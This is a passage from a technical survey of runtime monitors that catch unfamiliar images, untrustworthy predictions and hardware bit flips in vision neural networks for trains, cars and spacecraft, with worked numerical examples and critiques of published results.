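Both images contain the same four brightness values, so a check on average brightness or contrast could not distinguish them. The VAE can, because no code makes its decoder produce an image that is bright at the upper left and lower right. However, the divergence is lower for the unfamiliar image, whose code lies exactly at the center of the standard normal distribution, so a supervisor that used the divergence alone would rank the two images in the wrong order.

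### Setting the threshold

The supervisor compares a score, such as 25, with an alarm threshold. Engineers usually set this threshold near the top of the scores for a set of normal images that the VAE did not see in training. The VAE rebuilds its own training images unusually well, so a threshold based on those would be too low and would cause too many false alarms.

Suppose there are 999 such images and the threshold is the 990th lowest score, roughly the 99th percentile. If a new normal image comes from the same source under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the false-alarm rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This argument works for any score, however poor the VAE, so engineers can't use it to estimate the detection rate and need examples of anomalies for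 that.

The required condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new images together does not change their joint probability. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold of their ODD method in the same way and state the same condition. In their tests, the share of normal samples that the method wrongly excluded stayed close to the target. But they took the test data from the same sources as the calibration data and did not examine what happens when operating conditions change.

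If normal scores follow a bell curve, a threshold at the 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Rain that raises every score by one standard deviation increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 9%, and a rise of two standard deviations increases it to 37%. Fog removes fine detail, which may make images easier to rebuild and so lower their scores. The supervisor could then raise fewer alarms just as the main network begins to miss people.

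A few hundred frames from different days and seasons represent the line's normal conditions better than ten thousand frames from one sunny afternoon, which show mostly the same few scenes. Engineers could also keep separate thresholds for dry weather and rain and use the ODD monitor to switch between them. If they recalibrate whenever alarms become frequent, the supervisor may stop raising alarms in conditions that the main network cannot handle.

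A supervisor can also use the calibration scores without setting a fixed cut-off for each frame. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* converts each new score into an empirical p-value, essentially the share of calibration scores that are at least as high. If conditions have not changed, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A statistical test combines them over time, so a long run of moderately unusual frames can raise an alarm even if no single frame stands out. As with the alarm filters described earlier, the combined evidence is weaker than it seems if successive frames are nearly identical.

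### Where SAFEXPLAIN places its detectors

In October 2025, SAFEXPLAIN released DLLib, an open software library for image-based deep learning. It includes VAE detectors that compare a network's inputs, activations (the values computed inside the network) or outputs with those from training. The anomalies a detector can find depend on which of the three it checks.

An input detector examines the camera image before the main network processes it. It can detect strange lighting, an unfamiliar background or a badly blurred lens, and engineers can keep using it when they replace the main network. However, it has no information about what the main network does with the image, so a new billboard beside the track may raise its anomaly score more than a person lying on the rails.

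A detector on the activations examines what the main network has extracted from the image, so it may detect that the network is processing an ordinary-looking image in an unusual way. Each value can be within its normal range while the combination is new, as Cheng and colleagues illustrate with two neurons. A VAE can learn which combinations normally occur. But if an early layer has discarded the signs of an anomaly, a detector on a later layer cannot recover them. Engineers also have to retrain the detector whenever they retrain the main network, because the internal values change.

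A detector on the output has much less data to process, such as a few boxes and confidence scores, or the six numbers that describe a spacecraft's position and orientation. It can catch a result unlike any in training, such as a pedestrian box as tall as a house, but not a wrong result that looks ordinary. For example, a network that misses a person on the track outputs "track clear", which is probably the most common output in the training set.

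These differences are a reason to use more than one detector, but each can add false alarms. If all three have a false-alarm rate of 1% and any of them can trigger a reaction, the combined rate is between 1% and 3%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Using all three also requires three VAEs. SAFEXPLAIN's description of DLLib gives neither detection rates nor running times for the individual placements, so it does not show whether the additional detectors are worth the extra false alarms and computation.

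### Unfamiliar images with low scores

The method relies on the VAE reconstructing unfamiliar images badly, but it often reconstructs them well. If the code in the four-pixel example had four numbers instead of one, the decoder could learn to copy any image exactly, and the unfamiliar image would have no reconstruction error. Real VAEs have a milder form of this problem. A long code preserves anomalies, but shortening it blurs even normal images. Orglmeister and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that reconstruction error alone often cannot separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

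Using the probability that the model assigns to an image does not solve this problem. Nalisnick and others, cited by Orglmeister and colleagues, found that such models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. This can happen with the four-pixel camera. If something covers the lens and all four pixels read 0.5, the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and the decoder rebuilds the image perfectly. The total score is 0.32, far below the 1.82 of the ordinary day image. The VAE scores the blank image as more normal than any image in its training set, which contained no blank images.

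Xiao and others proposed adapting the encoder to each test image and measuring how much the likelihood improves. This means retraining part of a network for every frame, which would be difficult for a camera that delivers ten frames per second. Cheng and colleagues describe an older remedy, which is to train a separate detector on the reconstruction error together with the main network's features and class scores. This detector needs examples of unfamiliar images for training, and the next anomaly may not resemble them.

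Orglmeister and colleagues, most of whom work for the German rail infrastructure company DB InfraGO, instead count an image as normal only if its code lies in the region that normal images occupy and its reconstruction is good. Their VAE learns typical codes, or prototypes, for each class. The divergence term pulls each image's code towards the nearest prototype of its class instead of towards zero. In the railway example, with a day prototype at 1 and a night prototype at −1, the image from the covered lens would have a code halfway between them and would no longer look typical.

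They also made the training apply only a weak pull towards the prototype inside the normal region, so that different images keep different codes and the decoder can still tell them apart. They replaced the squared pixel error, which led to blurred reconstructions whether or not the image was familiar, with LPIPS, which compares the features that a separate, pretrained network extracts from the input image and its reconstruction. LPIPS preserved more of the content but requires an additional network at run time.

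On CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, the redesign raised the prototype-based VAE's AUROC for similar but unfamiliar images from 71.7% to 76.3%. These figures use only the distances between codes and prototypes, with codes 1/24 as long as the image data. With the same setting, the revised version did slightly worse than the original on handwritten digits.

Their railway test is closer to real use. A camera on a commuter train recorded normal journeys, and a detection program cropped out what it identified as people and trains. After a manual check, the researchers had 8,351 images of people, 8,340 of trains and 5,001 of neither. The last group served as the anomalies, so these were real detection mistakes rather than pictures from an unrelated collection. The best combined score reached an AUROC of 88.8%, which means it rated the normal image as more anomalous in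 about one in nine random pairs of a normal image and an anomaly.

Orglmeister and colleagues attribute this relatively good result to the similarity of the railway images, which had the same viewing angles and varied little in weather or light. On more varied photographs in 100 classes, their method scored 65.3% at detecting unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, while a simple comparison with the nearest training examples in a conventional classifier scored 79.9%. The railway figure may therefore not hold in winter or on another line with different stations.

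### Small objects and harmless novelty

An important object can be too small to noticeably change the score for the whole image. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 1,000 of the roughly 361,000 pixels in a SMIRK frame. The VAE reconstructs the pedestrian badly, with an average squared error of 0.125, and everything else well, with an error of 0.005. The pedestrian raises the average error for the whole frame from 0.005 to about 0.0053, or by less than 7%, and wet leaves might easily raise it more. Shrinking the frame to save computing time makes this worse. The railway images were only 64 by 64 pixels, and a SMIRK frame shrunk to that number of pixels would leave about 11 for the pedestrian.

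The supervisor can score each detected object separately, as the railway test in effect did. *SAFE* (2023) does this for object detectors. It takes features that the main network has already computed for each object and passes them to a small additional network. That network learns from ordinary images and from copies with deliberate, misleading changes, so it needs neither real anomalies nor a computationally demanding generative model such as a VAE. According to the paper, SAFE outperformed the best earlier methods on several benchmarks. But any method of this kind can examine only objects that the main network has found, so it cannot score a pedestrian that the network has missed.

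Fixed regions avoid that dependence. *Unexpected Condition Detector for Industrial Safety using Deep Generative Models* trains separate detectors for the robot arm, the conveyor belt and two pallets. This also prevents the detectors from learning accidental connections between distant parts of the scene. A camera above a train door could use the same arrangement, since the door always appears in the same place. The arrangement is less suitable for a moving car, because the important part of the image changes as the road bends.

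High benchmark scores can also be misleading. The difference between an image and its reconstruction contains ordinary reconstruction noise as well as any anomaly, according to the slides for *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024). In that study, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues used explanation methods to find which parts of an image had caused a VAE-based detector to raise an alarm. In many cases the detector had flagged the image for wrong or misleading reasons. A benchmark counts such an alarm as correct because the image does contain an anomaly. In use, the detector may raise a false alarm when the same misleading feature appears in a normal image, or miss an anomaly when the feature is absent.

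Some alarms correctly flag something new but harmless, such as fresh graffiti on a station wall or a passenger in carnival costume whom the main network recognises without difficulty. Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous, which raises the question of what a supervisor should detect. Engineers can reduce harmless alarms by running the main network on both the original image and its reconstruction, and reacting only if the two outputs differ. The graffiti would then usually cause no alarm, because the network would locate the people on the platform in the same positions even if the reconstruction omitted the graffiti. However, the main network must run twice per frame, and a blurred reconstruction can erase a distant person and cause a false alarm.

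## Detecting predictions that should not be trusted

A neural network can misread an image that closely resembles its training data. Training lowers the average error, so the network may still misread a few rare poses or colours if correcting them would make the common cases worse. It may also have learned a shortcut, such as associating pedestrians with pavements, that fails when someone crosses an empty road. Overlapping objects can also leave too little information in an ordinary image for the network to read it correctly.

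Checking for unfamiliar images does little against such errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 2,693 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes that also supplied the detector's training data. The detector found only 64.3% of the people in the photographs. Three established OOD detection methods then scored the photographs using the detector's internal values. Their AUROC for separating photographs with a missed person from the rest was between 52.5% and 54.3%, barely better than chance, because the photographs with missed people were not unusual enough.

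### Comparing internal values with those from training

An early way to monitor the inside of a network comes from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. It relies on a common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Each such neuron is therefore either off (zero) or on (positive). In the last few layers, an active neuron often indicates that the image contains some high-level feature, such as a wheel. The method has four steps:

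1. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, they record which neurons in one late layer are on and off.
3. They add all patterns that differ from a recorded one in at most γ positions. The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance.
4. In operation, the monitor looks up the set for the class that the network has chosen, and raises an alarm if the current pattern is not in it.

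Suppose the layer has six neurons and the training images of pedestrians produced the patterns 110100, 110110 and 100110. The network classifies a new image as a pedestrian, with the pattern 110000. This differs from the first pattern in one position, so the monitor raises an alarm if γ is 0 but not if γ is 1. Another image, also classified as a pedestrian, produces 011001. Its nearest recorded pattern is four positions away, so it causes an alarm for any γ up to 3. The set of accepted patterns grows quickly with γ, from 3 of the 64 possible patterns when γ is 0 to 16 when γ is 1 and 38 when γ is 2.

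A real layer has far too many possible patterns to list, so Cheng and colleagues store them in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes/no questions. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron. These diagrams become impractical above about 200 neurons, so for larger layers engineers select the neurons that most influence the class score.

On handwritten digits, the monitored network was wrong on 1.19% of the test images. The last column of this table follows from that rate and the two published columns before it:

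| γ | Images with an alarm | Alarms that were for errors | Errors that raised an alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the last setting because the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of images and almost a third of its alarms are justified. At this setting, it also misses about five in six errors. In a second test, on stop signs with γ at 3, 54.54% of the alarms were for errors. The percentages would fit a sample of 240 images with 11 alarms, six of them for errors, so this better result may rest on very few cases. The paper also applies the method to a network that picks out the vehicle directly ahead on a motorway, but gives no figures for it.

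The monitor's one firm guarantee is that any pattern it reports as new is absent from the stored set, which its inventors see as an advantage in certification. However, a new pattern does not necessarily mean a wrong answer, and in the digit test most new patterns accompanied correct answers.

An on/off pattern also discards how strongly a neuron responds, since 0.01 and 10 both count as on. A range monitor instead stores each neuron's lowest and highest training values, as the OMS monitor in the runway experiment did. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons and five training points. In three points, the first neuron's value is at most 0.2 and the second's is at least 0.5. In the other two, the first value is at least 0.6 and the second is at most 0.3. The ranges of all five points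 form a box from 0.1 to 1.0 for one neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the other. A new point at (0.6, 0.7) lies inside this box although no training point is near it. If engineers first group the training points into two clusters and draw a box around each, the new point falls outside both boxes, which together cover only an eighth of the original area.

Wu and colleagues also draw "bad" boxes around the values that accompanied wrong decisions. The monitor accepts an image whose values lie only in the "good" boxes, marks it as uncertain if they lie in both kinds, and rejects it otherwise. Drawing the bad boxes requires examples of errors, and a well-trained network makes few on its training data. The traffic-sign network in the 2018 experiment classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so engineers would have to collect its errors on other images.

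Boxes ignore how values vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$D_c(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}$$

Here h is the list of internal values for the new image, and μ_c is the average of these lists over the training images of class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each value varies and which values rise and fall together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary a lot. The supervisor computes the distance to each class and raises an alarm if the smallest distance is above a threshold.

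Suppose two values each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and a correlation of 0.9, so they are usually high or low together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and a range monitor would probably accept both. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the second point combines a high value with a low one. To estimate Σ, engineers need more training images than there are values in the list, or the matrix has no inverse. The formula suits classes whose values form a single oval cloud. For other shapes, a supervisor can instead measure the distance to the nearest training examples, which requires storing those examples.

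That nearest-example distance did well at detecting unfamiliar photographs in the tests by Orglmeister and colleagues described earlier, with an AUROC of 79.9%. Zimmermann and colleagues used a similar distance to look for missed people in familiar photographs and got an AUROC of 54.3%. The two tests used different networks and images, but the gap suggests that feature-space distance is much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at detecting mistakes on familiar ones.

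The network computes its answer from the values in its last layers, so two images with the same values there get the same answer. If a traffic cone produces values typical of pedestrians, no monitor that reads only those values can distinguish it from a pedestrian, whether the monitor compares patterns, ranges or distances or uses a VAE. A monitor on an earlier layer might, if the difference is still present there and not hidden among harmless variations.

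### Looking for doubt in the outputs

The simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the maximum softmax probability falls below a threshold such as 0.9. The network has already computed this value, so the check adds almost no computation. It works when the output is divided between classes, as when raw scores of 2.0 and 1.8 become 0.55 and 0.45. But raw scores of 5 and 1 become 0.98 and 0.02, and so do −5 and −9, because softmax depends only on the difference between scores. The check therefore misses confident errors, and a threshold high enough to catch them would usually reject a large share of correct answers too.

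An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task, and its supervisor treats disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose three networks give one object pedestrian scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and another object scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Both average 0.6. The first object probably looks ambiguous, while the answer for the second depends on which network is used, often because the training data contained too few similar cases. Each additional network requires another inference, and the supervisor raises no alarm if all the networks make the same mistake.

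In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), SAFEXPLAIN researchers Aldomà, Brando and colleagues tried an arrangement that uses less computation because most images need only one of the main models. An additional network, the meta-classifier, estimates the probability that the first model will classify the image correctly. If the estimate exceeds 0.9, the first model answers. Otherwise the image goes to a second model, which specialises in images that the first meta-classifier rejected, and then if necessary to a third. The second and third models each have their own meta-classifier. If all three meta-classifiers reject the image, the system gives no answer and can, for example, reduce the vehicle's speed.

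The test used 12,630 photographs of German road signs. The first model alone was wrong on 37.5% of them. The whole cascade gave a correct answer for 64.1%, a wrong one for 7.9% and none for 28.0%. The first meta-classifier stopped 85% of the first model's errors (4,038 of 4,738) and 16% of its correct answers. The remaining 700 errors passed with an estimated reliability above 0.9.

The cascade's first model was weak. The network in the 2018 experiment with activation patterns misclassified only 3.27% of images from the same road-sign collection, even though it gave an answer for every image. A better first model would leave fewer errors for the cascade to find, and they would probably be harder to detect. Aldomà and colleagues say their scheme also works with more accurate models, but they did not test it with one.

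A supervisor can also check whether predictions are consistent from one frame to the next. If a car travelling at 70 km/h is 30 metres from a pedestrian, the distance a tenth of a second later should be about 28 metres, and the pedestrian's box should be about 7% taller. The supervisor can raise an alarm if the box vanishes, jumps sideways or shrinks. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes combining three such checks: whether the current output is within its limits, whether it has oscillated in the recent past, and whether its trend will soon take it out of bounds.

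Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single wrong output rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, whereas an error that persists can. Consistency checks are best at catching outputs that change from frame to frame, so they can miss persistent errors. If the network misses a person in every frame, its output is consistent. When they published, Kaakai and Raffi had no results for the checks over time, only for single-image checks of brightness and blur on photographs of welds.

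*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, by Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), proposes a monitor that predicts whether a network's outputs will cause harm, rather than whether they are wrong. In one of the paper's two simulated cases, an aircraft taxiing on a runway has to stay within 5 metres of the centerline, and a network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from that line. The safety metric is the actual distance minus 5 metres, so it is positive when the aircraft is too far away. A forecasting model takes the network's recent outputs, recent values of the metric and the operating conditions, and predicts a range of probable values for the next moments. The monitor uses the upper, more pessimistic end of that range.

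This approach ignores harmless errors, such as when the network labels a horse-drawn carriage as a truck but the car still keeps a safe distance. It also works for a purchased network whose internal values the buyer cannot read. Sharifi and colleagues found that forecasts could predict violations with acceptable delay, and that the Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate forecaster when it looked ahead by only the minimum reaction time. But the method needs the actual offset. An aircraft can get this from satellite navigation, but a car has no comparable measurement of its distance from a pedestrian whom its camera network has missed.

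### Objects that the detector missed

An object detector outputs no confidence score for objects it misses. It computes many candidate boxes, scores each one, and discards those below a threshold, often 0.5. If the best candidate for a person scores 0.3, the output omits that person and gives no measure of doubt about whether the road is empty. A supervisor could examine the discarded candidates, but these also include many shadows and posts, and for some people the detector never produces a usable candidate.

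Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to predict from the whole image whether the detector has missed someone. They ran YOLOv8 on COCO training photographs with people in them and labelled a photograph unsafe if at least one person had no matching box. A box matched if its intersection over union (IoU) with the person's true box was at least 0.5. The IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

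The monitor combines two descriptions of the image. One comes from three internal layers of YOLOv8, which specialise in small, medium and large objects. The other is a list of 768 numbers from DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled images. A small trainable network relates the two descriptions to each other and reduces each to a list of 64 numbers, e_1 and e_2. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

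$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\|e_1\|\,\|e_2\|}$$

Training pushes the score towards 1 for safe photographs and towards −1 for unsafe ones. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below 0.843, the cosine of an angle of about 32 degrees. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to a right angle, which gives a score near 0. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm by default if a very strange image makes both descriptions meaningless.

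With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all photographs. When the three OOD methods filtered the photographs instead, the detector found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the photographs they accepted. The monitor's AUROC was 92.9%.

The monitor sets aside photographs in which it predicts that people were missed, but it does not find those people. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded scenes, because the test photographs contain four people on average, and a crowd is easy to recognise even when individuals in it are easy to miss. A supervisor that did this on a train would slow the train at every busy station. Readers also cannot tell from the 84.5% figure how many photographs the monitor rejected to achieve it.

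The comparison with the OOD methods favours the new monitor, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because those methods were trained only on safe photographs, not on failures. A more conventional network with the same labels and both descriptions reached 83.7%, so the angle itself contributes little. A network with the same labels but only the DINO description reached 69.1%. Most of the new monitor's advantage seems to come from training on the detector's actual failures and combining its internal values with an outside description.

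The benefit shrinks on unfamiliar images. On six collections that included drawings, tattoos and bad weather, the average share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%, and filtering by nearest-example distance raised it almost as much, to 32.8%. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, which means about 16% fewer missed people among the accepted images, compared with 57% fewer on familiar photographs. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for new kinds of image as well, but this contradicts its results table.

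DINO has to run in addition to the detector. The version used has 86 million weights. The paper gives no measurement of the delay this adds, but it suggests running the check only every few frames. If a camera delivers 10 frames per second and the monitor checks every fifth one, a car travelling at 70 km/h covers almost 10 metres between checks.

### Computing the answer more than once

Engineers have long used redundancy against hardware faults. In double modular redundancy, two units perform the same operations, and a difference between their results reveals a fault. With three units, a majority vote can also override the faulty one, as long as only one fails at a time, as *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) explains. The system can then keep running, which matters more for a spacecraft close to its target than for a car that can stop.

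Running exact copies of a network doesn't help if the network itself is wrong, because they all make the same mistake. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (Caro, Brando and Abella, 2024) therefore gives each copy a slightly different version of the image, for example with some added noise. The changes should preserve the image's meaning but alter nearly every number in the calculation. Because the results then differ a little even when nothing is wrong, the supervisor can't compare them bit by bit and has to check whether they mean the same thing, for example whether the copies detect a pedestrian in roughly the same place with a sufficient score.

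The accompanying software, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), runs the detector YOLOv4 on two or three versions of each image. Users can choose from 17 changes, including mirroring, blurring, brightening and shifting by a few pixels. The program maps the resulting boxes back onto the original image and merges them by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. If YOLOv4 scores a pedestrian 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 in three versions and the threshold is 0.5, taking the maximum keeps the detection, while averaging and majority voting discard it.

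The researchers tested the scheme on COCO and on KITTI, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. They ran it without faults and with a random fault in the calculations of either one copy or all copies at once. The documentation does not include the number of errors the scheme caught. Which changes to an image are suitable depends on the task. For example, mirroring works for pedestrians but not for a satellite with an antenna on one side, because the mirrored image shows an object that does not exist.

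Variation in a network's predictions across altered versions of an input can also serve as a measure of uncertainty. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) alters individual objects in an image and calculates how much the detector's scores and box positions vary. As with ensembles, a wrong prediction looks reliable if it stays the same across the altered versions.

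How much redundancy helps depends on how many errors the channels share. Suppose that each of two channels misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as glare, that affects both. With p for the miss rate of one channel and β for the shared fraction, the joint miss rate is approximately

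$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

This is about 0.108%, or eleven times the rate for independent channels. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Adding a third channel affected by the same glare would reduce the total only to 0.100%, so engineers gain much more by removing common causes than by adding copies.

Common-cause failures are hard to avoid in perception. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) points out that two vision algorithms in a car will probably use the same video feed, so a faulty camera affects both. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) warns that designers cannot assume that errors are independent, even when the networks receive data from different sources.

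Newer measurements indicate that the shared fraction can be far more than a tenth. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, collected 2,000 images from each camera on a car in the CARLA simulator. A single detector made at least one mistake on 31.1% of the images from the center camera. This detector and a second one of a different design both made mistakes on 29.0% of the images, compared with about 12% if their errors were independent. When the first detector instead processed pairs of images, one from the center camera and one from a camera 30 centimetres to the side, it made mistakes on both images in 28.7% of the pairs, compared with about 10% if the errors were independent.

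These figures overstate how often the two results share errors, because a single missed object makes the whole image count as wrong, and the two results may miss different objects. Nagao and Machida therefore also counted errors object by object. The single detector was wrong on an average of 19.4% of objects per image, including false detections. The two detectors shared errors on 9.6% of objects, and the results from the two cameras shared errors on 15.5%. Even with a perfect rule for choosing between the results, the second detector could remove about half of the errors and the second camera about a fifth. The overlap also depends on which detectors are paired. Two similar versions of YOLO shared errors on 16% of objects, while the best pair of different designs shared errors on 7%.

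SAFEXPLAIN runs all its altered images through one network, so in this respect they are more like the second camera than the second detector. But a mirror image changes the input more than a small sideways step does, so the overlap may be smaller.

No merging rule is perfect, and each simple rule favours one type of error. Keeping every box that any detector reports reduces missed people but also keeps every detector's false detections. Requiring all detectors to agree removes most false detections but loses every person missed by at least one detector. Nagao and Machida measured the effect as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes. With five detectors, it rose from 0.522 to 0.563 when one report was enough and fell to 0.410 when all five had to agree. A supervisor can also pass a disagreement on as an alarm without resolving it.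 This may be the best use of two channels, because a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one.

### Choosing between the monitors

The approaches differ in how much computing time they need as well as in what they detect:

| Monitor | Most useful for | Extra network runs per frame | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal patterns, ranges or distances | Unusual internal values | None | 16–69% of errors on handwritten digits (Cheng and colleagues, 2018); close to chance for missed people (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
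| Maximum softmax probability | Divided scores | None | High scores for clothing shown to a digit network, described earlier |
| Cascade with meta-classifiers | Errors of a weak classifier | One to three | 85% of the first model's errors on road signs (Aldomà and colleagues) |
| Checks over time | Flickering outputs and dangerous trends | None, or a small forecaster | Two simulated vehicles (Sharifi and colleagues) |
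| Failure prediction with DINO | Missed people in familiar scenes | One large network | People found rose from 64.3% to 84.5% in accepted images (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
| Second detector or altered image | Errors that the channels do not share | One per additional channel | About half of object errors shared by two detectors (Nagao and Machida) |

The figures in the last column come from different tasks, so they cannot be used as a ranking. A ranking requires comparisons on the same images, and the two from 2026 had different results for monitors that read internal values. In the runway experiment, such a monitor did better than the image-based one on unaltered images. On COCO photographs, methods of this type barely did better than chance. The runway network looks for one kind of object from a narrow range of positions, so its normal internal values may be much easier to describe than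 those for people in arbitrary scenes. If so, a monitor's results for docking with one known satellite are a poor guide to how it would perform on a city street.

Running several monitors helps only to the extent that they miss different errors, and the formula for common causes applies to them too. A range monitor and a Mahalanobis monitor on the same layer will probably share most of their misses. Frame-to-frame checks add more because they use different evidence, and they need little enough computation to run continuously. But a person in dark clothing against a dark wall may produce ordinary internal values and no box in any frame or altered copy. Detecting that person probably requires a sensor that does not depend on visible light, such as radar or a thermal camera.

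## Detecting hardware, sensor and timing faults

A supervisor that looks for strange images or doubtful predictions does not check the equipment itself. Engineers have detected equipment faults in conventional computers for decades. Most of their methods also work for neural networks, although some need a lot of computing resources because the networks are so large.

### How radiation flips bits

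A charged particle that passes through a chip leaves a track of electric charge in the silicon. If enough charge collects at a memory cell, the stored bit flips. The cell still works and holds the right value again once the computer rewrites it. Bit flips also happen on the ground, mainly because of neutrons from cosmic radiation and traces of radioactive material in the chip, but much less often than in space.

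*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit. At that rate, a network with 25 million 32-bit weights (800 million bits) would average one flip every two and a half days. In geostationary orbit, an extreme solar event can temporarily raise the rate to 10⁻² per bit per day, or about 93 flips per second in the same network.

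The damage depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, an 8-bit exponent e and a fraction f stored in 23 bits:

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+f)$$

A weight of 0.5 has e = 126 and f = 0. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e and turns the weight into 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by only about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit subtracts 64 from e, which makes the weight practically zero, but a network with millions of weights usually still works without one of them.

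In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) found that nearly all weights in three common image classifiers are close to zero, so their top exponent bit is 0. In ResNet-50, one of the three, flips of this bit caused 99.8% of the misclassifications that came from bit flips in weights.

Many onboard networks store their weights as 8-bit integers, so a bit flip cannot make a weight extremely large. If one step of the integer stands for 0.01, flipping the top bit changes the weight by 1.28. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) note that this format prevents most catastrophic failures but makes each remaining bit more important.

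Silent data corruption is a wrong result with no crash, error message or other warning. Studies disagree on how wrong the result has to be to count. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a neutron test of ResNet-50 by Agiakatsikas and others. Radiation changed the numerical output without a crash in 2,932 of 5,985 runs, but changed the predicted class in only 46 of those. The rate of silent corruption is therefore 49% if any changed number counts and 0.8% if only a changed class does.

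### Activation limits

If damaged memory changes a weight to 10³⁸, the layers that follow produce huge values, so a supervisor can look for values that never occur in normal operation. Small layers added to the network compare the activations with set limits. These limits work like the range monitors described earlier, except that they apply to a whole layer and are meant to find damaged memory rather than wrong predictions.

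Geissler and colleagues recorded the limits for ResNet-50 on 143,000 training images. They then made 100,000 test runs, each with one random bit flip in a weight. The flip silently changed a correct classification into a wrong one in 1.8% of runs, and the limits detected 99.7% of these cases. The limits also detected practically every misclassification caused by flips in the activations. But 18% of the alarms in another network, VGG-16, were for flips that had not changed the class.

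The supervisor can also replace an excessive value and let the network continue. Setting the value to zero worked better than lowering it to the limit, because a value at the limit still has the same effect on later layers as a strongly present feature. In a test with traffic-camera images, Geissler and colleagues treated a misclassification as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable. The most frequent critical error from bit flips in the weights was labelling a pedestrian as a car. Setting excessive values to zero prevented more than 99% of these cases.

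Activation limits need only one or two comparisons per value and no retraining. They miss faults that leave activations within their normal range, and faults are more likely to do so when the weights are 8-bit. Ma and Bloom add that limits protect classifiers better than they protect networks that output a quantity. A classifier is right as long as the correct class has the highest score, whereas a docking network's distance estimate depends on the exact size of its internal values. A bit flip that changes the estimate from 20 to 22 metres may not push any activation past its limit.

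An unfamiliar image can also exceed the limits. To find the cause, the supervisor can reload the weights from a protected copy and run the same image again. If the alarm disappears, a bit flip probably caused it. If it remains, the cause is more likely the image or permanent damage to the chip.

### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and a checksum can verify the product without repeating the whole multiplication. Suppose that A contains the inputs to a layer and B its weights:

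$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the two rows of A gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by B gives (62, 72). The columns of AB must add up to these two numbers, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a bit flip turns the 22 into 30, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the program detects the error.

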